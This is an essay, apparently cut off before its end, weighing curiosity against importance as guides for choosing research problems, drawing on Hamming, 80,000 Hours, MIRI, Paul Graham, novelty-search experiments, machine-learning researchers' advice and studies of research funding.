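# Curiosity or importance as the guide to choosing research problems

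## The case for choosing important problems

Choosing which research question to spend months or years on may matter more than technical skill. Skill determines how well a person answers a question, but even a fine answer to an unimportant question changes very little.

Researchers hear two conflicting pieces of advice about how to choose problems. One is to do curiosity-driven research, choosing each next step because it is interesting and not because it serves a stated goal. The other is to find the important problems and work on those. "Important" has two senses here. In *You And Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) meant importance to a science, or how much a solution would change what a field knows and can do. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, mean importance to the world, or how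 much a solution would improve people's lives or their chances of survival. A theorem can transform its field without saving any lives. Concern for the second kind of importance motivates much of the work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

### Hamming's question

Hamming gave his talk on 7 March 1986 to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research. He had spent thirty years at Bell Labs and had often wondered why good friends there who worked at least as hard as he did achieved less. He attributed much of the difference to misapplied effort.

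Hamming's best-known evidence is a series of lunch conversations at Bell Labs. After the physicists he ate with had left because of promotions and a Nobel Prize, he joined the chemists' table and asked what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later he asked why they were at Bell Labs working on problems that were not important and would not lead to anything important, and the chemists stopped welcoming him.

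Hamming's rude question rests on two claims. The first, which he thought obvious, is that someone who does not work on an important problem is unlikely to do important work. The second is that the average scientist, as far as he could tell, spends almost all his time on problems that he himself expects neither to be important nor to lead to important ones. Scientists who want to do important work are then acting against their own beliefs, and they can fix this by changing either the goal or the work. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, for which Hamming offers only his own observation. The first is close to a tautology, and it gives no reason to look for important problems deliberately, since people can reach them in other ways. Paul Graham, an essayist and start-up investor, replies to Hamming that interest is the better guide.

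Hamming called a problem important only if someone had an attack, his word for a plausible way to start making progress. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which nobody at Bell Labs worked on during his years there, although success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important," he told the audience. His definition combines two ideas, and the argument is easier to follow if they are kept separate. Importance is how much a solution would matter, and an attack is what makes the problem workable now.

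Hamming said that great scientists keep a list of 10 to 20 important problems that they do not yet know how to approach, because they cannot predict when a way to attack one will turn up. When a new idea bears on one of these problems, they drop everything else and pursue it. He repeated a story, which he said he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had gathered data that would have revealed nuclear fission. They were busy building more equipment and had not analysed the data, and a European group discovered fission first.

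Hamming set aside time to keep such a list. For years, from Friday lunch onwards, he would discuss only "great thoughts", such as how computers would change science. This took up about a tenth of his working week. At the time, nine in ten experiments took place in the laboratory and one on a computer, and the Friday discussions led him to tell the company's vice presidents that the proportions would reverse. They thought he was a crazy mathematician. By his account he was right, and he used the forecast to decide where to move his own work.

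Richard Hamming also thought that researchers could sometimes make an assigned problem important. Someone who cannot choose the assignment may still have some choice about which question it answers. A military job required Hamming to solve a problem on an early digital computer that the best analogue machines could not handle, and he was getting the answer by a crude method. Then he realized that his report could show, for the first time, that a digital machine could beat analogue ones at the kind of problem they were built for. He reworked the method into an elegant one that gave the same numbers, and it carried his name for years.

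The success story in the talk is Dave McCall, one of the chemists, who stopped Hamming in the hall that autumn and said the remark had bothered him all summer. "I haven't changed my research," McCall added, but he thought the exercise was well worthwhile. He became head of his department within months and later a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard the other chemists' names again in scientific circles, and concluded that they had been unable to ask themselves the question.

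If McCall went on with the same research, a better choice of problem cannot explain his rise, which weakens Hamming's argument. McCall may already have been working on something important and spent the summer confirming it. Or the kind of person who thinks for months about a lunchtime remark may be more likely to be promoted. The story fits either explanation. Hamming also took most of his lessons from scientists who had succeeded, which is a biased way to learn what causes success.

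Hamming also wanted people to care about the important problems they took up. He said that most great scientists are completely committed to their problem, and that those who are not "seldom produce outstanding, first-class work". He thought the subconscious works on whatever filled the day, so a person who thinks about one problem day after day eventually wakes up with the answer, if their attention isn't divided. He considered commitment necessary but not sufficient. This brings him closer to the advocates of curiosity than his lunchtime questioning of colleagues suggests, because it is hard to see how most people could stay that absorbed in a problem that bores them.

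Hamming also warned against refusing to work on small problems. Walter Brattain promised, almost in tears, that his Nobel Prize would not change him, but within weeks he could work only on great problems. Claude Shannon had the same trouble after he created information theory. Hamming said such people stop planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow". His rule therefore allows small problems that might lead to something bigger. This is sensible, but it weakens the rule, because the only test is what the researcher honestly believes, and an optimist can see promise in almost any problem.

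### Importance as arithmetic

Hamming declined to say what made work significant and told his listeners that they knew what he meant. Effective altruists try to measure it. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which takes its name from the length of a working life, advises people on careers that do good, and the formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of one more person's work into three factors. Importance, also called scale, is the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more person represents: an eleventh researcher adds 10 per cent to a field of ten, and the same person adds 0.01 per cent to a field of ten thousand. Multiplied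 together, the middle terms cancel:

$$
\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra researcher}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher}}
$$

*Research skills*, 80,000 Hours' guide for people considering research, uses tractability much as Hamming uses the requirement that a researcher have a way to attack the problem. Its counterpart to Hamming's antigravity example is a perpetual motion machine, which nobody should work on even though it would solve the world's energy problems.

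Unlike Hamming, 80,000 Hours also considers a problem's neglectedness, or how few people already work on it, because the first people into an area take the easiest opportunities. If returns diminish logarithmically, which it considers the most plausible pattern, a problem with ten times the resources is about ten times harder for the next person to advance. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* notes in a footnote that returns can instead increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Many young research fields are that small, so a high neglectedness score may overstate the value of joining them.

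The same factor is also a reason not to trust curiosity. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, recalls that at 16 the problem that interested him most was climate change. He had not compared it with other problems. People around him were talking about it, and it appealed to him because it was scientific and he was a geek. Interests picked up this way lead many people to the same problems, where an additional person helps least. According to 80,000 Hours, universities also give high status to intellectually interesting and theoretical work, and that status does not track a question's social value very well. The problems most researchers find fascinating will therefore tend to be crowded. This argument is much weaker for someone with unusual interests.

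Personal fit is a fourth multiplier. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* defines it as the ratio of a person's productivity in a job to the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. In research, this means how productive someone would be on a problem compared with a typical researcher working on it.

Suppose a typical researcher does 20 units of good a year on problem A and 4 on problem B. Someone who would be typical at both should choose A. If B fascinates her but she would still be typical at A, she would have to be more than five times as productive on B as the typical researcher to do more good there, because 4 × 5 = 20. But her fit with A matters too. If A bores her so much that she would do half as much good there as a typical researcher, she would do only 10 units a year on A. She would then do more good on B if she were more than two and a half times as productive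 there as the typical researcher.

A factor of five is plausible if research output is a product of several abilities, as William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested. These include finding a good question, seeing how to tackle it and recognising a worthwhile result. 80,000 Hours calculates that someone 50 per cent above average on eight such abilities would produce about 26 times the average. By the same multiplication, being that far above average on four is enough for a factor of five. But it is hard to know in advance who will have such an advantage. The guide cites a study of mathematicians in which each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, went with 4.5 per cent more citations later. Olympiad scores predict citations, but only weakly, and a feeling of fascination may well be an even weaker predictor.

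In the scoring system that 80,000 Hours built on the formula, two points stand for a factor of ten, so A's fivefold advantage comes to about 1.4 points. 80,000 Hours treats any gap of three points or less as a close call, and has reasonable confidence only from four points, a factor of a hundred. Its personal fit score also spans four points. A's lead is therefore well inside the margin of error and fit ought to decide the choice, which favours people like the one in the example. Importance overrides fascination only where the gaps between problems are enormous. Some can be that large, since the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. Raw scores sometimes put one problem 10,000 times ahead of another, though 80,000 Hours does not believe that the true differences are so large. Such gaps are much easier to imagine between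 whole causes than between two questions in the same laboratory, so the formula is more useful for choosing a field than for choosing next year's project.

80,000 Hours leaves a good deal of room for fascination in its advice to would-be researchers. Its guide lists intellectual curiosity among the signs of a good fit, along with "the potential to become obsessed with a topic", because expertise can take decades of focused practice. It holds that fit may matter more in research than in other kinds of work. The guide gives two ways to combine fit with importance. One passage tells readers to pick a field largely by fit and to use its relevance to pressing problems "at least as a tie-breaker"; another suggests narrowing the fields by relevance first and choosing from the shortlist by fit. A reader with one strong passion could get different answers from the two. The guide also grants that Darwin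 could hardly have foreseen what his notes on island birds would lead to, and that there is "certainly an argument for curiosity-driven research", but it recommends looking for topics that motivate the researcher and are also more likely than average to matter. 80,000 Hours' *How to balance impact and doing what you love* adds that the two goals conflict less than people suppose, since people who enjoy their work are more likely to excel at it over the long run.

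Todd is harder on passion in his book *80,000 Hours* (Penguin, 2026). According to Publishers Weekly's review, he finds "follow your passion" misleading and would replace it with "get good at something that helps others". In an EconTalk interview, *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), he says the slogan is right that intrinsic motivation is very valuable, but objects that people hear it as an instruction to match a career to their existing hobbies. Most young people name sport, art or music, and those fields account for a couple of per cent of jobs. This is good advice for a school-leaver, but it is less relevant to a chemist choosing between two open research questions, one of which she finds more absorbing.

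### MIRI's bet on basic research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out to work on problems that matter to the world, and this led it to abstract mathematics. Nate Soares explained the reasoning in an essay for MIRI.

MIRI reasons backwards from the danger. A machine much more capable than people could do great harm if its designers did not understand how it worked, and they could not rely on trial and error, because they might not get a chance to correct the first serious failure. Powerful search processes also find solutions that nobody expects. In 2002 the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation that left out radio waves would never have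 exposed this. Designers therefore need theory before they build, and MIRI looked for the missing theory by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

MIRI's example was a computer the size of Jupiter with one goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers know how to solve a task by brute force when it comes with a score. The solver treats every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about its surroundings, discards those that conflict with what it observes, and picks the actions that the rest predict will score highest. It never has to look inside a hypothesis. But diamond comes with no score, so the machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and check their bonds, and still manage this after revising the model to represent atoms as protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody could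 write a program that did this, even with unlimited computing power, and MIRI concluded that a concept was missing.

MIRI kept the puzzles from this method that were tractable, uncrowded and critical, meaning that people could not safely leave them for a machine to solve. These filters closely resemble the three factors. MIRI considered the controversial step to be its claim that solving simplified puzzles will help with real systems whatever their design. In support, it cited chess, where Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfectly, and a machine beat the world champion 46 years later.

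Nate Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell turned them into three lines of mathematics that others could build on. Soares thought that alignment was still at the notebook stage and that haste was essential, so he recommended slow work on grounds of urgency. He also said that most people at MIRI had arrived with a taste for getting the foundations of things right, and that MIRI wanted them to pursue the directions they found most compelling. These researchers had looked for the most important problem and arrived at the kind they already loved. That could reflect good personal fit, or their taste could have influenced the search. MIRI's essay "Embedded Curiosities" defends the curiosity itself.

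Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, assessed the bet in 2017, having already given MIRI a grant. Its staff had put more than 100 hours into writing out a detailed case for the research, and the version they found most persuasive was a simple one that treated it as basic science. Work that begins from a sense of fundamental confusion has an outstanding record, with Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein and Alan Turing among its successes. (A list of successes says little about how often such work fails.)

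The assessment found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design a real one or fix its faults. Few AI researchers outside MIRI advocated for the work. Reviews of MIRI's papers by seven computer science professors and a graduate student suggested that the research would reduce the risks less than other technical work could. A rival approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, looked more promising. Open Philanthropy's lead on technical AI safety put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help at about 20 per cent if little other alignment research took place, and at about 10 per cent otherwise. Soares answered that probability theory had been useful in AI even though nobody had built a perfect probabilistic reasoner, and that he expected the same kind of benefit from MIRI's work.

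Ten per cent was enough to justify some funding, because hardly anyone else would pay for the research, but the assessment gave only lukewarm support to funding more of it. All three factors shaped that verdict, since the stakes were enormous and there were few competitors, but the odds of progress were poor. The assessment rated the odds lowest if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of the day, and events have moved in that direction, since the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks.

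By its own account, MIRI focused on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that their own research, or anyone's, would produce results in time. MIRI now does public outreach and research on the technical side of AI governance, and it calls for a halt to AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem. In the autumn of 2026 its work included AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and a memo on China's willingness to engage in global AI governance. MIRI has not lowered its estimate of the danger. Its leaders still considered the problem important, but they had stopped believing in their "attack", Hamming's term for a workable way to approach a problem.

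## The case for following curiosity

Choosing research problems by importance requires a forecast, and forecasts about research are often wrong. MIRI, for example, chose its problems with unusual care, but its leaders lost faith in the work within a decade. Advocates of curiosity conclude that a strong interest is the better guide. Paul Graham (2019) makes this case in *The Bus Ticket Theory of Genius*, using people who collect old bus tickets as his example.

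### Graham's argument

Bus ticket collectors remember differences between tickets that most people would never notice. They don't collect tickets for money or to impress anyone. Graham thinks people who do great work often begin with a similar interest in something most of their contemporaries would have found pointless. His recipe for genius is "to have a disinterested obsession with something that matters", where "disinterested" means free of ulterior motives.

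One argument for following curiosity is that intense interest in a subject suggests ability and reduces the need for determination. People without mathematical aptitude seldom find infinite series interesting, so an obsession with series is a sign of ability. Obsessed people also don't have to push themselves as hard.

Another premise is that paths to new ideas tend to look unpromising, because other people would already have explored them if they looked promising. Graham adds that nobody can tell in advance which paths are good. An ambitious person who chooses by apparent promise will therefore stick to explored paths, and the discoveries elsewhere will be made by people who would have gone there anyway. Darwin studied individual species closely because he was very interested in them, not because he foresaw a great discovery. Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician, sat for hours with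 a slate working out what happens to series. Graham objects to the idea that such people were "laying the groundwork" for later discoveries, since they had no such plan.

80,000 Hours and Graham draw opposite conclusions from crowding, but the 80,000 Hours argument is weakest for people with odd interests, whom Graham has in mind. Still, crowding elsewhere doesn't make an unpromising path good. Most unpromising paths look bad because they are bad, so Graham needs some way to distinguish an obsession like Ramanujan's with mathematics from one like a collector's with old bus tickets.

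Graham offers three rough tests of whether an obsession is promising. It is more promising if it involves creating something and not just consuming what others have made, if the subject is difficult, especially if other people find it harder than the obsessed person does, and if the person is talented. But an obsession can pass all three tests and still apparently be a waste of time. Isaac Newton had three obsessions: describing the world with mathematics, alchemy and theology. Graham regards the last two as apparently complete wastes of time. Yet alchemy would have passed the tests, because it involved making things, it was difficult, and Newton was talented.

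Graham acknowledges that following curiosity is risky. Newton came out ahead because one of his bets succeeded well enough to make up for the other two, but someone else might make only bad bets. Graham suspects that this happens quite often, though nobody knows how often because such people don't become famous. Hamming's examples leave them out too. Timing also matters, and Graham says we might never have heard of Darwin if he had been born in 1709 instead of 1809. A cautious researcher can follow the obviously promising paths, but may miss something wonderful. Another option is to move among several genuine interests according to which is going well, at the risk of never getting deep enough into any of them.

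He likes Hamming's question about the important problems of one's field, but says that it "may be overfitting a bit". In statistics, overfitting means matching past cases so closely that a rule works badly on new ones. He also asks what people would choose to do with a free year if the project had to be fascinating but would probably not matter.

Graham's argument still depends on importance, though. "Series matter, and bus tickets don't," he writes, and that is the only difference he gives between Ramanujan and the collector. Hamming wants researchers to judge importance before they start, whereas Graham thinks they can mostly judge it only afterwards. Graham also means importance to a science or an art. Nothing in his premises implies that an obsession will lead to problems that affect people's lives or survival, so his argument gives an effective altruist much less reason to follow curiosity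 than it gives a scientist who would be happy with any great discovery.

Graham (2023), in *How to Do Great Work*, puts still more weight on interest. He lists three requirements for a line of work: natural aptitude, deep interest and scope to do something great. But he tells readers not to worry about the third, because ambitious people are already too conservative about it. He says curiosity both drives the work and shows where to go. He argues that planning works only for achievements that someone can describe in advance. A child can decide to win a gold medal and keep at it for years, but nobody could have set out to discover natural selection. He recommends doing whatever seems most interesting at each stage and keeps the best options open for later, which he calls "staying upwind".

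His alternative to Hamming's question also changes. In 2019 he asks about an interesting project that probably wouldn't be important. In 2023 he asks what readers would do if they took a break from "serious" work, and says the answer is "probably more important than it seems", because researchers have often half-noticed an important problem nearby and dismissed it because it didn't look important. He also says they are more timid in choosing problems than in solving them, partly because of fashion and partly because a problem can take years, while a possible solution may take days to try.

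This is a plausible account of experts, but Graham gives no evidence for it. He also claims that curiosity "never lies", which is hard to reconcile with Newton's alchemy. He offers a better safeguard in a footnote, where he says that people excited by an idea the authorities dismiss should be able to say precisely what the authorities are missing, and that those who can only say "they don't get it" are on the way to becoming cranks. Later in 2023 Graham condensed the recipe in an essay on superlinear returns. A blogger's post, also called *How To Do Great Work* (2023), gives a version that begins with aptitude and deep interest and omits the requirement of scope.

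### Searching without an objective

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reached a similar view from experiments with simulated robots. They used evolutionary algorithms, programs that repeatedly take the high scorers from a population of candidate solutions and copy them with random changes. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argued that such a score can mislead. For example, the way out of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, is to push the fingers further in, but a score based on the distance between the fingers would reward pulling.

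Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour for being new. In a maze it works like this:

1. Each robot, steered by a small neural network, runs for a fixed time, and the program records where it finishes.
2. The program compares that spot with the finishing points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their day.
3. Robots that finish far from all the others score highly, and the most novel join the archive.
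4. High scorers reproduce, with small changes to their networks, and the cycle starts again.

The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

$$
\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)
$$

The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley compared this with a conventional search that rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and with a search that picked parents at random. In the hard maze, dead ends lay close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. The table shows how many runs produced a successful robot.

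| Maze | Novelty search | Search for the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, the search for the goal took about three times as long as novelty search, and in the hard maze it did no better than chance. Novelty search also did better with a two-legged robot learning to walk. Once its robots had tried a few ways of falling over, they could do something new only by staying upright. They covered 4.0 metres on average over 50 runs, against 2.9 for robots that the program rewarded for distance.

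The last row of the table shows that the method fails when two walls are removed. Robots could then wander into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search therefore works when the objective is misleading and the surroundings limit how many different things a robot can do. Lehman and Stanley expected it to struggle in other very large spaces too, and warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply "better".

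Later experiments confirmed the main result. *Abandoning Objectives* describes a 2009 replication in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested harder mazes, with 100 runs of each method, and the search for the goal never succeeded in the hardest one. It also found that rewarding surprise, meaning behaviour that differs from what one would predict from earlier generations, worked about as well as rewarding novelty in the less extreme mazes. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), the search for the goal solved the easiest of three maps in all 50 runs and the other two in none. On the last map, novelty search succeeded in 14 runs, and Sugar Search, a newer method that also ignores the goal, succeeded in 24.

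These were toy problems, and the networks that solved the hard maze had only about 33 connections on average. Stanley and Lehman nevertheless applied the lesson to human invention in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, where they point out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody was aiming for it. The general reason, according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious the objective, the less a measure of closeness to it helps in choosing the next step. That fits research well, since a physicist in 1850 who ranked projects by their resemblance to a computer would have ranked them badly.

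The best evidence that the lesson applies to people comes from a computer-generated image of a skull, which Stanley describes in a set of workshop slides. People had arrived at the skull through a series of earlier images. A program that rewarded resemblance to the skull produced terrible results, even after 30,000 generations, because the earlier images looked nothing like a skull. People had kept those images because they found them interesting for other reasons. This is closer to curiosity than the maze is, since people find some new things interesting and ignore most of the rest. A good sense of what is interesting could narrow a researcher's search, as the outer walls narrowed the robots'.

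Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to get a robot through the hard maze, whereas a scientist may work on a few dozen problems in a career. A scientific community can send people in all directions because one success may make up for everyone's failures, but that does little for the people who failed. The experiment is therefore a better argument for variety among researchers than for any one person following curiosity.

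The robot experiments are much stronger evidence against crude measures of progress than against having a goal. The goal-seeking robots were scored on their straight-line distance to the goal and could not use a map to spot dead ends. A researcher with a goal can notice that the direct route is blocked and work on something that looks unrelated. Hamming asked for a plausible way to start, which need not resemble the finished answer.

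Nobody had asked for a skull, so the example shows that people who followed their interest found something good, not that they could find a particular thing somebody needed. Novelty search did find a particular thing in the maze, because the maze was enclosed and the robots eventually went nearly everywhere, but research has no such boundary. This hardly matters for a science that would welcome many different discoveries, but it is a serious objection to following curiosity when one specific problem has to be solved by a certain date.

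Lehman and Stanley also had to decide which differences counted as new. They compared robots by where they finished, because the task was to get somewhere. The method also worked with many other choices, such as recording each robot's position 200 times along the way. But when they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, which treats equally distant places on opposite sides of it as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Their definition of novelty included a judgement about what matters, much as Graham's recipe does with the words "something that matters".

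### What machine-learning researchers advise

Machine-learning researchers often use "research taste" to mean practised judgement about which questions and approaches will prove fruitful. In *Practicing AI research*, Wei tells people to choose research that fulfils them but warns that some tastes lead to much more impact than others. He thinks most researchers, himself included, should spend more time choosing problems.

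In *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), who studies how to fool and attack machine-learning systems, describes a text file where he records any idea that might make a good paper. When he finishes a project, he skims the file and picks whatever seems most interesting, exciting or important at the time. An idea therefore has to appeal to him twice, months or years apart, before he works on it. He pursued about one in five of the ideas, and nearly ten papers came out of the list. His fifth most cited paper began as a note that there were lots of systems for detecting manipulated inputs and that someone should try to break them.

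Carlini also passed over several ideas that turned out to be important. One was to train a network with a hidden "backdoor", so that it misclassifies chosen inputs and otherwise behaves normally. He considered it in the summer of 2017 but decided it probably wouldn't be interesting, and other researchers published the idea that year. This supports Graham's claim that nobody can tell in advance what matters. But it is a problem for Graham's remedy, because Carlini misjudged what was interesting as well as what was important. Carlini cautions that the system suits someone who works alone in a young field with more good ideas than people to try them. In his 2026 essay *How to win a best paper award*, he leans further towards importance, calling taste the most important skill and urging researchers to aim for impact instead of piling up publications.

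If taste were reliable, experienced people should agree about which projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model. At first, when two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident, and to 77 per cent on a final set that kept only clear preferences. The best AI model matched that set 60 per cent of the time. Researchers can agree and still be wrong, and machine-written proposals may be harder to tell apart than human ones. Still, the first figure suggests that a quick opinion on whether a project is worthwhile depends more on who gives it than on the project.

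Curiosity can also mislead a researcher for years. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine-learning researcher agarriga describes his fascination as a student with Bayesian machine learning, a mathematically elegant way for models to represent their own uncertainty. He believed that mastering something so difficult would let him see truths that few others could. Once he had mastered it, he understood why it would never work. By Graham's tests the obsession was promising, since the subject was difficult and he was able. He now distrusts any approach that offers a lot of mathematics and "promise" before it has impressive results, and prefers to build on methods that already work.

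The clearest dissent from Graham comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. His *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) distinguishes two ways of deciding what to do next. In idea-driven work, a researcher reads a paper on how to do something, thinks of a way to do it better, and tries it. In goal-driven work, the researcher pictures a new capability and solves whatever problems stand in the way. Schulman recommends goal-driven work for most people because researchers all over the world read the same papers and have the same ideas, so idea-driven work often duplicates someone else's. A specific goal leads researchers to questions that nobody else is asking. It also keeps them motivated through difficult periods and lets a team divide the work.

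His own example is his attempt to teach a simulated humanoid to run. While he was working on it, DeepMind published striking results on Atari video games using a method called Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided that it did not suit teaching robots to run. He stayed with another family of methods, policy gradients, and developed the algorithms he is now best known for. His goal kept him from following the other researchers, an effect that Graham attributes to obsession.

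Schulman is closer to Graham than his labels suggest. He chose running as a goal partly because the end result excited him, and then chose problems that served it. An earlier goal, teaching a robot to tie knots, came from his supervisor, and its most influential result was a solution to a subproblem that he had not expected. But he sides with Hamming on importance to the field. He thinks that when smart, hard-working people fail to do great research, it is mainly because they work on unimportant problems, and he tells readers to ask at the start whether a project could bring a tenfold improvement or only 10 per cent. As for curiosity, he suggests spending perhaps one day a week on something completely different, though he had not tried this himself.

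More recent advice also warns against following the crowd. In *Zen and the Art of Machine Learning Research*, Morris (2026) argues that temperament matters more than talent, and that people become researchers by reading and building things together. According to parmsam's notes (2026), *Temperament matters more than talent in AI research*, Morris advises studying fundamentals, such as the mathematics behind training, over fashionable topics that will soon change. He also considers inexperience an advantage, because many older researchers still optimize for performance at small scale.

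AI has since made Schulman's warning about duplicated work more pressing. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, gave a coding agent a few papers to start from and a generic outline of the research process, and found that it could produce a plausible workshop paper after a few hours of computing. Researchers who read a paper and improve on it a little now compete with software that does the same. But faster experiments also make odd ideas easier to try. A researcher who can test a hunch in an afternoon is a little more like Lehman and Stanley's robots, because they can try many more ideas that turn out to be wrong.

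## What studies of scientists show about the disagreement

Hamming and Graham both argue mostly from people who succeeded, which can be badly misleading. Suppose 10,000 scientists follow an obsession and ten of them do great work, while 1,000 aim at important problems and five of them do. Two thirds of the great scientists were obsessives, so anyone who read their biographies would recommend obsession. Yet the scientists who aimed at important problems were five times as likely to succeed. With different numbers, the same method could wrongly favor aiming at important problems. A fair comparison has to start with everyone who tried, including those who failed. Few studies do this, and nobody seems to have randomly assigned scientists to follow either their curiosity or a list of important problems.

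### Whether anyone can foresee importance

Hamming's advice assumes that scientists can recognise an important problem before they solve it, which Graham doubts. In the 1960s two American government agencies looked for evidence by tracing useful technologies back to their origins.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports a Pentagon study of 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for anything new since the previous model and used documents and interviews to trace it to the people who first had the idea and tested it. They documented 710 of these "events" and classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. In 61 per cent of cases, the original researchers had been trying to meet a specific need of a weapon system. Chalmers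 Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that undirected science, meaning research intended only to extend knowledge, accounted for 0.3 per cent of the events.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of undirected science, commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *TRACES* (1968) followed the histories of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, as far back as the 1850s. About 70 per cent of the events it found were "non-mission" research, which sought understanding without special regard for its use. For example, the history of magnetic ferrites, materials used in early computer memories, began with work on crystal chemistry in 1895.

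Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. The Hindsight teams generally traced technology no further back than 1945 and science no further than 1935, and treated everything older as existing knowledge. In the TRACES histories, about 70 per cent of the non-mission events took place more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the events in research with a specific application in mind. Suppose 70 of 100 events were non-mission. A 20-year window would leave 21 of those 70 and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, because work aimed at an application tends to come later. The non-mission share would fall from 70 per cent to between 41 and 53 per cent.

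That is still far more than Hindsight found, so the time window cannot be the whole explanation. Hindsight covered improvements to existing kinds of weapon, whereas TRACES covered inventions that were new at the time, which probably owed more to recent science. The TRACES teams also decided for themselves what counted as non-mission research. Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way of welding aluminium. Each study's result also suited the budget of the agency behind it.

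Some of Hindsight's details support Graham. Its investigators looked closely at a sample of important scientific contributions and found that the researchers' peers had disagreed sharply about whether the approach was any good. In each case the person who turned out to be right had broken with the group, moved away and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also thought it unlikely that people who wanted a smaller, more rugged amplifier, but knew no wave mechanics, could have invented the transistor. But basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. This is a good reason to aim directly at a problem that needs a solution soon.

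But Hindsight and TRACES have the same bias as the biographies, because they started from research that had proved useful. Even if 61 per cent of the useful work aimed at a specific need, we don't know how much other work aimed at a need and produced nothing. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat avoided part of this problem in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) by starting from grants. They followed 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. About 10 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent, and 30 per cent produced papers that later patents cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in how likely patents were to cite them. This is better evidence than either 1960s study provides that useful results come from both kinds of work, though a patent may be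 worthless and a basic researcher may have chosen the question for its importance.

Experts do have some foresight. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 NIH grants with the output of the funded research. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for grants with scores in the best fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. Reviewers can apparently tell a strong proposal from a weak one more easily than they can rank the strong ones. They also judge the applicant and the method as well as the question, so the scores are only a rough test of whether people can foresee importance. In the review *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*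 (revised January 2026), Boudreau notes that researchers have done little causal work on peer review.

Someone who follows Hamming can therefore expect to weed out poor problems, but has little reason to trust their ranking of the good ones. All of these measures also concern importance to a science or to technology, not the number of lives saved.

### Whether interest raises output

The effective altruists' personal-fit multiplier can favour the more interesting problem, but only if interest raises output enough.

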